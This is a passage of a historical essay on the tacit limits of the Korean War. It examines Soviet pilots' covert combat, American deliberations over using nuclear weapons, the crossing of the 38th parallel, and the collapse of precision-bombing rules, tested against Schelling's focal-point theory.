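"No Soviet combat" was the kind of all-or-none limit that Schelling favoured, so breaking it should have led Washington to expect worse. Washington had good evidence of the breach by March 1951, but the two powers did not go to war. A narrower limit survived, under which neither government would acknowledge that they were fighting each other. Lineer likewise concludes that the war changed the rules to allow combat that both sides could deny.

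The charge of hindsight applies here too, since one can always call whatever did not happen the real limit. But the refusal of the Russian leaflets and the Navy's misleading statement in 1953 suggest that American officials were following a rule like this at the time. A Soviet admission or a formal American accusation would clearly have broken it.

Only the two governments needed to recognise this limit, and wide publicity could have destroyed it, whereas the Yalu limit on bombing would have worked just as well if the public had known about it. In the interview, Carson describes a similar argument he made with Allison Carnegie about the spread of nuclear weapons. American leaders kept quiet about some countries' nuclear programmes, including Israel's, because they feared that exposure would convince other governments that the rules were failing and lead them to start their own.

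A focal point can therefore work without being public, as long as it stands out to the governments involved. Schelling's theory explains the line between Pyongyang and Wonsan less well. That line kept Soviet pilots and wreckage away from UN troops, but a line a few miles further north would have done so too.

The secret was hard to keep because thousands of people knew or guessed it, including radio operators, prisoners and pilots like Holm. But few of them had proof that they were free to publish. The Soviet government controlled its press, and the American government controlled the intercepts. Both governments also tightly controlled their own forces, since a single Soviet pilot captured after chasing a bomber to Seoul could have ended the pretence. The Joint Chiefs themselves approved what the Navy left out about a single dogfight.

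Both governments also had to keep preferring silence, because either could have broken it alone. China and North Korea had to keep quiet as well. Weeks points out that in Carson's theory, a government's choice to stay silent depends partly on whether the others do, but the theory does not explain how the others decide. Here, China had asked for the Soviet air cover and had good reason to protect it.

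Winter-Levy thinks such secrets have become harder to keep because commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators now expose many covert operations. They might also expose some hidden breaches of a limit on AI. Carson expects governments to adapt by denying more of what everyone can see.

Carson also admits that collusion can encourage the behaviour it conceals, because a government that doesn't expect exposure has less reason to stay out of a war. American silence made it safer for Stalin to keep his pilots in Korea. Soviet records credit Soviet forces with shooting down 1,097 aircraft there.

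## Why no nuclear weapon was used

Any breach of the limit on nuclear weapons would have been public at once, whereas Washington and Moscow could keep quiet about Soviet pilots. In every year of the war, American leaders considered using nuclear weapons, and they left a fairly full record of why they held back. Their reasons changed with the fighting, and hardly any concerned an understanding with the enemy.

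### Truman's remark and Attlee's visit

On 27 July 1950, as UN forces fell back towards Pusan, Truman said he was not considering the atomic bomb for Korea, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Truman And The Atom Bomb* (1950). The landing at Inchon removed the immediate danger, but the question of using the bomb arose again when Chinese troops appeared in the autumn.

*Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010) describes a memo on using the bomb that Paul Nitze sent Acheson on 4 November. Nitze thought that a bomb used only against military targets might help the UN force and would do little harm to civilians. He still advised against it because the United States was fighting in the UN's name, and he feared "world-wide repercussions" that could put the country in a weak moral position.

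By the end of November 1950, the Chinese offensive had thrown the UN forces into retreat. On 30 November, Truman told reporters that the United States would take whatever steps the military situation required (Truman, 1950, *The President's News Conference*). When one of them asked whether that included the atomic bomb, he answered, "That includes every weapon that we have," and added that its use had always been under active consideration. He also said he did not want to see it used, because it killed innocent men, women and children who had nothing to do with the aggression.

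A few questions later, Truman said that the military commander in the field would have charge of the weapon, which sounded as if MacArthur could decide to use it. The White House issued a correction the same day, saying that only the president could authorise the use of the bomb and that he had not done so.

Pauly suggests that Truman had put himself in a position where admitting how much he disliked the idea of using the bomb would have weakened the threat that was supposed to restrain the Soviet Union. A president in that position can't easily announce a limit, even if he keeps it, which may be one reason this one stayed unwritten.

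Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that evening that Britain wanted the fullest consultation before any decision, and that he would fly to Washington, as The Oregon Statesman (1950) reported. Canadian diplomats were worried too. The Department of External Affairs' *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), a memorandum of 3 December, said that soldiers saw the bomb as "just another weapon" but that the public saw it as much more. It argued that using the bomb in Korea would endanger the Western alliance and waste the ultimate strategic weapon on an area of secondary importance.

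After talking privately with Attlee on 7 December, Truman told the full meeting that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. Philip Jessup, an American ambassador who was present, recorded the exchange in a single copy that he kept out of the official account (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*).

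Truman's promise to the prime minister lasted about a day. His advisers had advised him beforehand not to make any commitment that restricted the United States. On 8 December, Robert Lovett reminded him that a wartime agreement had required British consent to any use of the bomb, that leading senators had strongly objected to it, and that American diplomats had negotiated it away in 1948. In the final communiqué, quoted in the National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), Truman said only that he hoped the bomb would never be needed and wished to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

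Attlee's visit shows that an alarmed ally could get a private assurance from the president but could not limit what he was free to do.

### Were there any targets?

Officers who opposed using the bomb often said that Korea offered no worthwhile targets. Analysts working for the American command in the Far East tested this claim by reviewing the winter's fighting. *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target* (Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues, 2012), a wartime study now available online, examined a Chinese army of three divisions thought to be camped around one village on 25 November 1950. If the army was where friendly intelligence placed it, a single airburst that night could have destroyed it as a functioning force, but the analysts gave that intelligence a low rating.

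*Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* quotes estimates from a retrospective Army study for this and three later opportunities:

| Place and time | Bombs | Estimated Chinese troops destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Taechon, late November 1950 | One of 40 kilotons | 15,000–20,000 |
| Pyongyang–Chorwon–Kumhwa triangle, late December 1950 | Six of 40 kilotons | Nearly 100,000 |
| North of the Imjin River, late December 1950 | Six of 30 kilotons | 30,000–40,000 |
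| Opposite Wonju, early January 1951 | Two of 40 kilotons | 6,000–9,000 |

There were targets that winter, but finding them in time would have been hard. The analysts had months to work out where Chinese troops had been on a given night, while a commander would have needed to know that evening and have a bomb ready. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the bombs, and the armed forces kept none on standby.

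The analysts also considered whether UN forces were vulnerable to nuclear attack. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons* describes a March 1951 report to MacArthur from Johns Hopkins University, which considered whether UN troops, their headquarters at Taegu, their airfields and the port of Pusan would have made good nuclear targets at the end of 1950. About 80 per cent of the UN's supplies came through Pusan, and the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs, would not have needed many to close the port.

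### Bombs in the Pacific

In April 1951 Truman had nine atomic bombs transferred from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military and sent to bases on Guam and Okinawa. *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* treats this partly as a veiled threat, but also says that the transfer was secret, even from MacArthur. The transfer could have worked as a threat only if Chinese or Soviet intelligence had noticed it.

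It makes more sense as preparation. Truman approved the conditional order to bomb Chinese air bases in the same month, and he may have intended the bombs for the same emergency. The article also mentions a theory that he dismissed MacArthur because he wanted a more reliable commander before any nuclear strike. That is possible, but MacArthur's public defiance of government policy was reason enough to dismiss him.

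Truman evidently did not regard the bomb as forbidden in all circumstances. He had said as much in November, and he was now accepting some drawbacks to have it available.

That autumn the armed forces tested whether they could use the bomb on a battlefield. In an exercise called Operation Hudson Harbor, they simulated atomic strikes on troop formations in North Korea's difficult terrain. They found it extremely hard to aim at the right place, and opponents of using the bomb used the result to support their case. By then the armies had stopped moving and begun digging in, so troops were no longer massed in the open as they had been the previous winter.

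The objections on record to using the bomb in Korea came from allied governments and from inside Truman's administration. American public opinion does not seem to have held him back. According to the same article, in November 1951 most Americans supported using the bomb there.

### "This false distinction"

Eisenhower was much readier than Truman to talk about using the bomb. On 11 February 1953, three weeks after he took office, his National Security Council discussed an area of about 28 square miles around the town of Kaesong, which both sides had been leaving alone because of the truce talks. General Clark reported that the enemy had filled it with troops and supplies. Eisenhower said it would make a good target for tactical atomic weapons, which are designed for use against forces in the field.

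General Bradley thought it unwise to raise the idea of using atomic weapons with the allies yet. Secretary of State Dulles then spoke about the moral problem and about Soviet success in "setting atomic weapons apart from all other weapons". He thought the United States should try to break down "this false distinction", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953). Eisenhower added that if the allies objected to atomic weapons, he might ask them to send three or more divisions instead. But he then ruled that nobody should discuss weapons or plans of attack with them.

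Dulles thought the Soviet Union had established the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons at American expense, but Schelling came to see that line as an asset to the United States.

The generals had practical doubts about using nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion at a Department of State* records a meeting with the Joint Chiefs that spring, at which General Lawton Collins, the head of the army, said he was very sceptical. The enemy had dug in deeply along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. He thought the UN side was the better target, because a bomb in Pusan harbour could do serious damage and a fleet landing troops on a beach would be "a perfect target". General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, hoped that if the United States used atomic weapons,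 it would use them on the bases in Manchuria, where they would be effective.

Nitze was answering civilian consultants who had asked why the State Department objected to trying out nuclear weapons in combat. He told the meeting that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using them, and that the question was whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. As disadvantages, he listed trouble with allies and possible Soviet retaliation in kind. He also worried that a bomb that achieved little in Korea would reduce the value of the whole stockpile by making enemies less afraid of it.

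The consultants raised the matter with Eisenhower on 31 March, and one of them, Deane Malott, wanted to use "a couple of atomic weapons" in Korea. Eisenhower said that perhaps they should. He had already said that using them would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and an advance to the narrow waist of the peninsula. But he could not ignore the effect on the allies, who expected to be the battleground in any atomic war. Dulles wanted to destroy the "tabu" on using the bomb, but he admitted to the National Security Council that the United States could not use it given world opinion at the time.

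### The plan of May 1953

On 6 May, Eisenhower asked whether four North Korean airfields might be suitable for testing the bomb's effectiveness. He told the National Security Council that he had come to see the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that any of the airfields was a useful target.

A week later Eisenhower suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than shipping ordinary shells across the Pacific to fire at dugouts. General John Hull, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, told him that a bomb that burrowed into the ground had produced something like an earthquake in tests, but might not destroy enough men and equipment to justify its use. There were no good strategic targets inside Korea. But the chiefs were eager to use atomic weapons in any operation outside Korea, and believed they would need a considerable number.

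Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, then told the National Security Council that if the war widened, allied governments might withdraw their troops from Korea and NATO would probably break up for a time. He thought many of the allies would return if the United States won quickly. He also expected the Soviet Union to intervene.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave written advice for the meeting of 20 May. They considered six courses of action and held that anything much beyond the current level of fighting would require atomic weapons on a large scale. They recommended air and naval attacks on China and Manchuria, an offensive to the waist of Korea, and "extensive strategical and tactical use of atomic bombs", all carried out with as much surprise as possible. They warned against using a few bombs at a time.

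The Joint Chiefs proposed a plan that would have broken the limit on nuclear weapons and the limit at the Yalu at the same time. They had no interest in finding a new limit between using no nuclear weapons and using many, so their plan differed from the gradual expansion from one nuclear target to the next that Schelling later warned of.

The National Security Council agreed that this plan should be a "general guide" if conditions called for stronger action, but it did not decide to use the bomb. The chiefs would still have needed the president's authority, and Eisenhower mentioned May 1954 as the date for the operation. He wanted to begin quietly planting the idea in the minds of allied leaders.

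Planning continued after the armistice. In late 1953 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed plans that included atomic strikes on China, Manchuria and Korea if the enemy resumed the war. Dulles asked the British and French for their views at a conference in Bermuda that December. He told the National Security Council that they put up "very stubborn resistance" to automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the communist side restarted the war.

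### Did nuclear threats end the war?

Dulles later said that the threat of nuclear war had brought about the armistice. In a January 1956 interview with Life magazine, he claimed to have faced down communist opponents three times, beginning with Korea in 1953. He called it "a pretty fair inference" that the policy had worked. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) points out that such a claim is hard to confirm, because one has to show both that the other side gave way and that it did so because of the threat. Even Dulles accepted that the full answer would have to wait for evidence of how his opponents had made their decisions.

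The timing fits his account poorly. On 31 March, Dulles told the National Security Council that it might now be possible to get an armistice on terms the previous administration had sought in vain, and the consultants were already discussing the communist side's "current proposals". The talks had therefore begun to move seven weeks before the council adopted the Joint Chiefs' plan. On 13 May, Smith called an armistice very likely, six days before he warned the British and Commonwealth ambassadors that the United States would not accept an indefinite stalemate if the talks broke off.

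Stalin's death in early March is an obvious alternative explanation for the war's end. The war was also expensive for China, which had gained little ground since 1951. Dulles could reply that he made his threat in March, or that later warnings helped to settle the last disputed terms. He privately thought the United States could not use the bomb, but that doesn't rule this out, since people can threaten things they don't expect to do. But showing that the threat ended the war would require evidence that a Chinese or Soviet leader gave it as a reason for settling, and Dulles had none. Schelling wrote in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that the threat's influence on the talks "remains unclear".

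### Which reasons mattered most

The lack of targets explains only part of the record. By 1953 the Chinese front line was a poor place to drop an atomic bomb, and the army's chief said so. But Hull and Vandenberg thought the weapons would work well in Manchuria, so the best targets were across the Yalu. As long as Washington was unwilling to cross the river, it had much less use for the bomb, so the limit on where the war was fought helped maintain the limit on nuclear weapons.

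Fear of Soviet retaliation is a stronger explanation than Tannenwald allows, even if American territory was fairly safe. Collins worried about Pusan and Inchon, and Eisenhower about Japanese cities, which were all much easier to reach. Threats to a government's army and allies can deter it. But Eisenhower thought he could reduce the danger by striking fast, so he treated it as a risk to manage, not an absolute bar.

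The allies' objections come up in nearly every discussion and made the bomb harder to use, though both Smith and Eisenhower hoped to overcome them by persuasion or by winning. Not all of this opposition was moral revulsion. Eisenhower said that Europeans feared becoming a battlefield, which is a reason to oppose nuclear war even for someone who sees nothing uniquely wrong with the weapon.

Truman spoke of the bomb with revulsion, and without prompting. Yet he allowed conventional bombing on a terrible scale. *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* cites an assessment made at the armistice that bombing had at least half destroyed 18 of North Korea's 22 major cities. If he objected to the atomic bomb because it killed civilians, he did not apply that objection consistently. More likely, he had come to see the bomb as inherently different from other weapons, as both Tannenwald and Schelling would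 expect.

Scarcity may have mattered in 1950, but by 1953 the Joint Chiefs were proposing to use bombs in large numbers.

No one in these meetings asked what limit the two sides might settle on after a first nuclear strike, or what new actions China would then feel free to take. Nitze came closest when he asked about Soviet retaliation. Judged by what leaders said in private, the nuclear decisions therefore support the rival views more than Schelling's.

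The United States was also fortunate never to have to make the hardest choice. As Schelling observes, the success at Inchon made it unnecessary to find out what Truman would have done if Pusan had been about to fall. The front held in early 1951, and in 1953 the truce talks succeeded before anyone had to act on the May plan. Eisenhower might have rejected that plan, but his remarks that spring give little reason to be confident that he would have.

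### What Schelling did not remember

In his Nobel lecture, Schelling acknowledged that there were more than enough reasons to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons early in the Korean War. But he did not recall the American government or public giving much weight to the fear that using them would show they were "usable" and destroy the chance to build a tradition of non-use.

This is a considerable admission from the person who did most to explain the tradition, because it would have suited his theory if Truman's advisers had thought they were protecting a valuable limit. His memory is not fully reliable. In the same passage he places Attlee's visit in the summer of 1950, during the fighting around Pusan, but it took place in December. The documents do support him, though, and not only for the early months. Nitze feared for the reputation of the stockpile and the moral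 standing of the United States. Neither he nor anyone else at these meetings argued for holding back so that the next government would hold back too.

The convention against using nuclear weapons therefore seems to have been a result of American restraint in Korea rather than its cause. American leaders refrained for a mixture of reasons, most of them specific to that war, and later governments inherited the precedent.

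The admission does only limited damage to Schelling's argument, because a convention can form without anyone intending it. The neighbour who stops hammering at ten may only be tired, but if he stops at ten every night, the people next door will come to expect it. The admission does mean that Korea is not evidence that a tradition of non-use can hold back a government that badly wants to use the bomb, because there was hardly any tradition yet.

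By 1953 the position had started to change. Dulles complained about the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons because it was already inhibiting the Eisenhower administration, whose leading members wanted to be rid of it.

### How the abstention became a tradition

In October 1953 Dulles was still saying that the administration must "somehow or other" manage to remove the taboo, and a few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document that described nuclear weapons as no less available for use than other munitions. Schelling, who takes these episodes from a history by McGeorge Bundy, doubted that such statements changed much. He wrote that "tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones", because they exist in people's minds and not on paper that somebody can tear up.

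In 1954 Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, who had succeeded Bradley as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed using atomic bombs to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Bundy thought they also wanted to make such bombs internationally acceptable. During a crisis over islands near Taiwan in 1955, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling suspects Dulles saw the crisis as a splendid opportunity. Nuclear weapons fired only at an invasion fleet would have killed no civilians, and the allies might have approved, but China did not invade.

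The first officials to think seriously about precedent wanted to set one for using nuclear weapons. They understood that a single successful use, in a case few people would condemn, might do more than any number of policy papers to remove the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

The Kennedy administration, by contrast, wanted NATO to depend less on nuclear weapons, and from 1962 its secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, campaigned for larger conventional forces in Europe. President Lyndon Johnson stated the tradition most clearly in September 1964. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said. He added that no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years," and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order.

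Johnson was campaigning for election, so his statement is not a neutral description of American policy. But Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years, as though the United States had built up an investment that a single explosion would destroy. Those 19 years included the Korean War, when nobody had thought of making such an investment.

Schelling adds the later wars in which a nuclear power fought an opponent without the bomb: the United States in Vietnam, Israel against Egypt in 1973, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Afghanistan impressed him most. The Soviet Union accepted a costly and humiliating defeat there, and he never read or heard any public discussion of its using nuclear weapons to avoid one.

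These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the competing explanations for Korea also apply to them. Guerrillas scattered through mountains are an even worse nuclear target than infantry in dugouts. Schelling himself did not count restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, because the prospect of retaliation was enough to explain it.

Some of Schelling's peacetime examples are more telling. In the 1970s the United States considered a neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that would kill mainly by radiation and do less damage to buildings. Opponents argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, and that this would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. The Carter administration did not go ahead with it. In the same decade somebody proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny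 thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea without argument. Neither a shortage of targets nor fear of a Soviet reply can explain these reactions. In both cases people gave up something of possible value to keep the line clear.

The Soviet Union may have done something similar. Throughout the 1960s it officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war certain to go nuclear. Schelling called this unacknowledged arms control, as real as if the two sides had signed a treaty.

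Schelling said that nobody knows what would have happened if Truman had used the bomb against the Chinese offensive. It might have repeated the horror of Hiroshima and strengthened the curse on nuclear weapons. Or it might have proved effective, saved lives on the American side, and become an ordinary weapon of war. He thought much would have depended on whether the targets were strictly military.

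He did not think the tradition was safe, either. If Iraq had used chemical weapons with devastating effect on American troops in 1991, he believed the United States would have been strongly tempted to answer with nuclear ones. He wanted the country to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, mainly because nearly 200 ratifications would reinforce the expectation that nuclear weapons would not be used. Yet he told Pauly in 2010 that writing down the tradition itself would make it "lawyers' business", with arguments over wording. The two positions are compatible, since a ban on testing supports the expectation without defining its exceptions, but they leave few ways to protect an unwritten rule by law.

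### Do ordinary people feel a taboo?

If the tradition rested on a widespread moral conviction, people should express that conviction when researchers ask them about particular cases. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a national sample of Americans a mock news story about a terrorist nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. Participants chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill similar numbers of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

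Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about a nuclear strike with far graver moral consequences. In their scenario, the United States could either invade Iran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. Close to 60 per cent of respondents approved of dropping the bomb.

These people were reacting to a short story and had no responsibility for the outcome, so their answers don't predict what a president would do. But the answers make it hard to believe that most Americans regard nuclear weapons as forbidden in all circumstances. Many seem to weigh the bomb's usefulness against its drawbacks, much as Eisenhower's council did in 1953.

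Schelling's account fits this better than one based on public revulsion, because a convention can survive among people who feel no horror at breaking it, as long as leaders expect one another to keep it. But it also means that the public might not stop a president who wanted to break the tradition.

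## Which lines held, which gave way, and whether geography explains it

The limits on nuclear weapons and on bombing Manchuria lasted until the armistice, but other limits gave way within months. Both sides' armies crossed the 38th parallel, and American commanders abandoned a rule against bombing towns after four months. Many of the same people made all these decisions, so an explanation of why the limit at the Yalu held should also account for the limits that failed.

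Terrain is an obvious possible explanation, since the Yalu is a river and the 38th parallel is only a line on the map. Schelling conceded that Korea's geography may have helped keep the war limited, because water surrounded most of the battlefield and a river unmistakably marked its northern edge. But he held that a limit gets its authority from what each side expects. If terrain mattered most, lines with a physical basis should have held better than lines without one, and each line should have stayed about as strong from year to year.

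### A line with "no defensive merit"

On the night of 10 August 1945, with Japan about to surrender, two American colonels had about half an hour to propose where the Soviet and American occupation zones in Korea should meet. One of them was Dean Rusk, later the State Department official who questioned the bombing of the Yalu bridges. Neither knew Korea well. Using a National Geographic map, they chose the 38th parallel, which left Seoul on the American side. Soviet troops kept to the line even though no American force arrived in the south until September.

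Five years later, many officials in Washington thought the line too artificial to respect. *Military Threats*, by Slantchev, cites a Pentagon memorandum of 31 July 1950 that called the parallel a "geographical artificiality", though it also described stopping there as the course least likely to provoke Moscow. General Collins later recalled that the Joint Chiefs thought the line had "no defensive merit whatsoever". The North Koreans could attack across it again whenever they were ready.

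The 38th parallel is awkward for Schelling's theory. Everyone involved could recognise it, but some took its lack of a physical basis as a reason to cross it.

Washington was cautious at first. On 11 September 1950 Truman approved a policy that would let UN troops operate north of the parallel to destroy the North Korean army. They could do so only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered North Korea and neither power had announced that it would enter or threatened to resist. Four days later the landing at Inchon broke the North Korean army, and unifying Korea suddenly looked easy. On 29 September Marshall told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north.

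### The warning through the Indian ambassador

South Korean units crossed the parallel on 1 October. On 3 October Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed too, but not if only South Koreans did. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the message reached Washington through other governments.

Panikkar believed the warning. So did Edmund Clubb, a China specialist in the State Department, who wrote that Washington could not safely treat it as a bluff. James Webb, the under-secretary of state, thought the real question was how far China would intervene.

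Acheson accepted the risk existed but pointed out that Beijing could disown anything it had said privately to an Indian diplomat. He told British officials that if the Chinese wanted to join the "poker game", they would have to put more on the table. The American ambassador in Moscow suspected a bluff, and Belgian and Swiss officials doubted that China would start a major war over Korea. On 12 October the CIA judged that China was unlikely to intervene openly that year.

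Panikkar's record made it easier to discount the message. In September he had reported that China would stay out unless a world war began, and he later reinterpreted the conversation behind that report as a sign that China might act. A British diplomat in Washington called him "volatile and an unreliable reporter".

Many scholars have blamed the Americans for what followed. Richard Ned Lebow and Anne Sartori, for example, argue that China's threats were clear and that Washington wrongly dismissed them. Slantchev disagrees, because on 3 October the Chinese leaders had not yet decided whether to fight. Mao did not win over the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, until 5 October. He ordered mobilisation on 8 October, but suspended the order to cross the Yalu on 12 October while he argued with Stalin about air support. He made up his mind on 13 October.

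The wording of the warning supports this reading. South Korean troops were already over the parallel when Zhou exempted them. If he had threatened to respond to any crossing, China would have had to act at once or back down. The exemption kept Beijing's options open, but it also made the limit harder to recognise, because it depended on the soldiers' nationality as well as on the line.

Slantchev is persuasive about Beijing's indecision but too generous to Washington. Under the policy of 11 September, a threat to resist was supposed to be enough to keep UN troops from going north, and Zhou had made one. American officials could reasonably have asked for confirmation before going on, and Webb did ask embassies for it, but American troops crossed on 7 October without waiting for a clear answer.

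Disbelief was only part of the reason. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if he met major Chinese units anywhere in Korea, he should keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. By then Washington was prepared to fight China inside Korea, provided the Soviet Union stayed out, so a more convincing messenger might have made little difference.

### Would China have stayed out?

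According to Slantchev, almost every historian thinks China would not have intervened if American forces had stayed south of the 38th parallel. One of them, Peter Farrar, argues that Beijing would even have accepted a buffer zone near the 39th.

Among the dissenters, Chen Jian stresses China's wider domestic and international concerns, and Shu Guang Zhang adds Mao's military optimism and his wish to punish American arrogance. A telegram of 2 October, in which Mao appeared to promise Stalin that he would send troops, was important evidence for an early decision. The text survives in the Chinese archives, but the message in the Russian archives says almost the opposite, that the Politburo was too divided to intervene. Slantchev concludes that Mao never sent the first version.

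Mao hesitated on 12 October, after American troops had crossed the 38th parallel, which is further evidence that he was not set on war from the start. When he did decide to intervene, he first planned only to hold a defensive perimeter and keep UN forces away from the Yalu. So China would probably have stayed out if the Americans had stopped at the parallel, and might have accepted a halt somewhat beyond it.

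Slantchev also uses a mathematical model to estimate when a Chinese threat could have worked. The model takes into account the size of the two armies, the value each government placed on Korea, and the losses from fighting and from backing down. By its estimate, China would have had a more than 80 per cent chance of deterring the Americans if it had openly committed a large force around the time of Inchon. By early October the chance would have been no more than about 20 per cent, even if China had revealed its full strength.

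Slantchev chose the model's input values himself and says the case illustrates his theory rather than tests it, so the percentages should not be taken literally. Still, the documents support the general result. A clear statement might have stopped the Americans at the parallel in mid-September, but the same statement would probably have failed three weeks later. The parallel was just as easy to recognise by then, but Washington expected to gain far more by crossing it.

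### The parallel in 1951

By February 1951 UN troops were again approaching the parallel from the south. According to Korean War Online's *The Crossroads*, another chapter of the Army's official history, many officials now saw the "thrice-crossed" line as a symbolic barrier and feared that the enemy would strike even harder if MacArthur's men crossed it again.

Acheson proposed on 23 February that there should be no general advance beyond the 38th parallel. He said that nearly all UN members opposed one, and that the enemy would settle for nothing less than a return to that line. The secretaries of the army and the air force wanted to announce this restraint, but the navy secretary thought that doing so would cause military harm.

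The Joint Chiefs objected to any halt at the parallel because a line that bound only one side would let the other build up its forces just behind it, and because news of the decision was sure to leak. They wanted MacArthur to place his troops wherever they would be safest. Marshall agreed and advised Acheson not to send his memorandum to the president. When MacArthur drafted a report to the UN that mentioned the parallel, Washington asked him to take the passage out.

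The parallel mattered more than it had in October, because crossing it had led to a war with China. But it affected the aims of the war more than the position of the troops. Acheson wanted to end the fighting somewhere near the parallel, while the generals wanted good defensive ground, whether north or south of it.

When truce talks opened in July 1951, the Chinese and North Korean delegates proposed the 38th parallel as the ceasefire line. The UN delegates refused because most of their front was by then north of it, on ground that was easier to defend. In November the two sides agreed to use the line of contact between their armies, with each side to withdraw two kilometres from it.

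A follower of Schelling could fairly call the line of contact a good focal point too, because each side could see the other's trenches. But this explanation is again open to the charge of hindsight, because the parallel would have fitted the theory at least as well. The negotiators chose the line of contact because returning to the parallel would have meant the UN side giving up strong positions, and because the delegates could trace a complicated line together.

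### "Military targets only"

The United States began the war with two rules for its bombers. The bombers had to stay out of China and the Soviet Union, and in North Korea they could make only precision attacks on military targets. Kim (2012), in *Limited War, Unlimited Targets*, finds that the air force kept the first rule fairly well throughout the war, but the second collapsed in November 1950.

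The precision rule restrained commanders at first. On 29 June the Joint Chiefs authorised attacks on air bases, fuel tanks, troop columns and other "purely military targets". When General O'Donnell asked to burn five North Korean industrial centres with incendiary bombs, MacArthur replied that he was not prepared to go that far yet because his instructions were explicit. Before a three-day attack on an explosives factory at Hungnam, planners gave the crews a diagram showing what each building was for. A worker later told American investigators that the bombers had obviously taken care to avoid the workers' housing.

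Even so, the bombs were too inaccurate for the rule to protect people who lived near a target. Air force analysts calculated that a single bomb had a 0.7 per cent chance of hitting a target 20 feet wide and 500 feet long. A B-29 needed to drop about 90 bombs to have an even chance of one hit. Most rail yards and factories were in cities, so many bombs that missed fell on houses. The South Korean government counted 4,250 people killed by American bombing in Seoul between June and September 1950.

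North Korea repeatedly complained to the UN that the bombing was indiscriminate. Kim compares North Korean figures with American records and finds that the North Koreans did not exaggerate the scale of the raids. Both sides recorded 500 tons of bombs on Wonsan on 13 July, and for a later raid the North Koreans counted 31 bombers where the Americans recorded 46. American records can't confirm the North Korean casualty figures, however, because the air force did not count civilian deaths.

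People on the ground therefore had no good way of knowing that the rule existed. A Chinese officer who mapped the American bombing could have seen that it stopped at the Yalu, but a North Korean officer in Wonsan saw bombs hit both docks and houses and could not tell which the crews had meant to hit.

The rule collapsed in the first week of November, after Chinese troops had beaten UN units at Unsan. On 3 November General Stratemeyer asked to burn the border city of Sinuiju. MacArthur refused but let him burn Kanggye and any other town that seemed to have military value. On 5 November MacArthur declared every installation, facility and village in North Korea a military target, apart from certain hydroelectric plants. Stratemeyer then ordered his pilots to destroy any building that could give shelter, whether or not enemy troops had reached it. On 8 November, 69 B-29s attacked Sinuiju.

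In the same week, Washington delayed MacArthur's attack on the Yalu bridges because bombs might fall on the Chinese bank. But it let the burning of the towns go ahead, and according to Kim, officials in Washington never stated a position on the new policy.

The official rule stayed in place, but commanders stretched the meaning of "military target" until it covered almost anything. Kim found air force photographs of villages captioned as supply areas and of a thatched farmhouse captioned as an enemy barracks. In May 1953 fighter-bombers broke the Toksan dam north of Pyongyang. The flood destroyed about 700 buildings and ruined thousands of acres of newly planted rice. An air force study had predicted that farmers would blame the communists for exposing their crops to attack.

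Terrain can't explain why one rule held and the other collapsed, because most of the bombed towns had no more natural protection than the airfields across the river. The enemy's likely response explains much more. North Korea had almost no air force left and could not burn an American city in return, while a raid on Manchuria might have brought China's aircraft south or drawn in the Soviet Union. The border was also easier to enforce, because Washington could tell from a map whether an order broke the rule. To judge whether a town really was a "supply centre", it had to rely on the commander who wanted to destroy it.

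### How much the terrain explains

| Line | Physical basis | What leaders expected if they crossed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Yalu, for American bombers | River | War with China itself, perhaps with the Soviet Union, and a break with allies | Held, apart from accidents and some pursuits |
| The Yalu, for the Chinese army | The same river | A hard fight, but one that might stay inside Korea | Crossed in October 1950 |
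| The 38th parallel, for UN troops in 1950 | None | A quick victory, with some risk of meeting Chinese troops | Crossed in October 1950 |
| The waist of Korea, from Pyongyang to Wonsan | Short line from coast to coast | Final victory within weeks | Passed in October 1950 |
| Military targets only | None | No reply in kind | Collapsed in November 1950 |
| The front after November 1951 | Hills and trenches | Heavy losses for little ground | Moved slightly, then became the armistice line |

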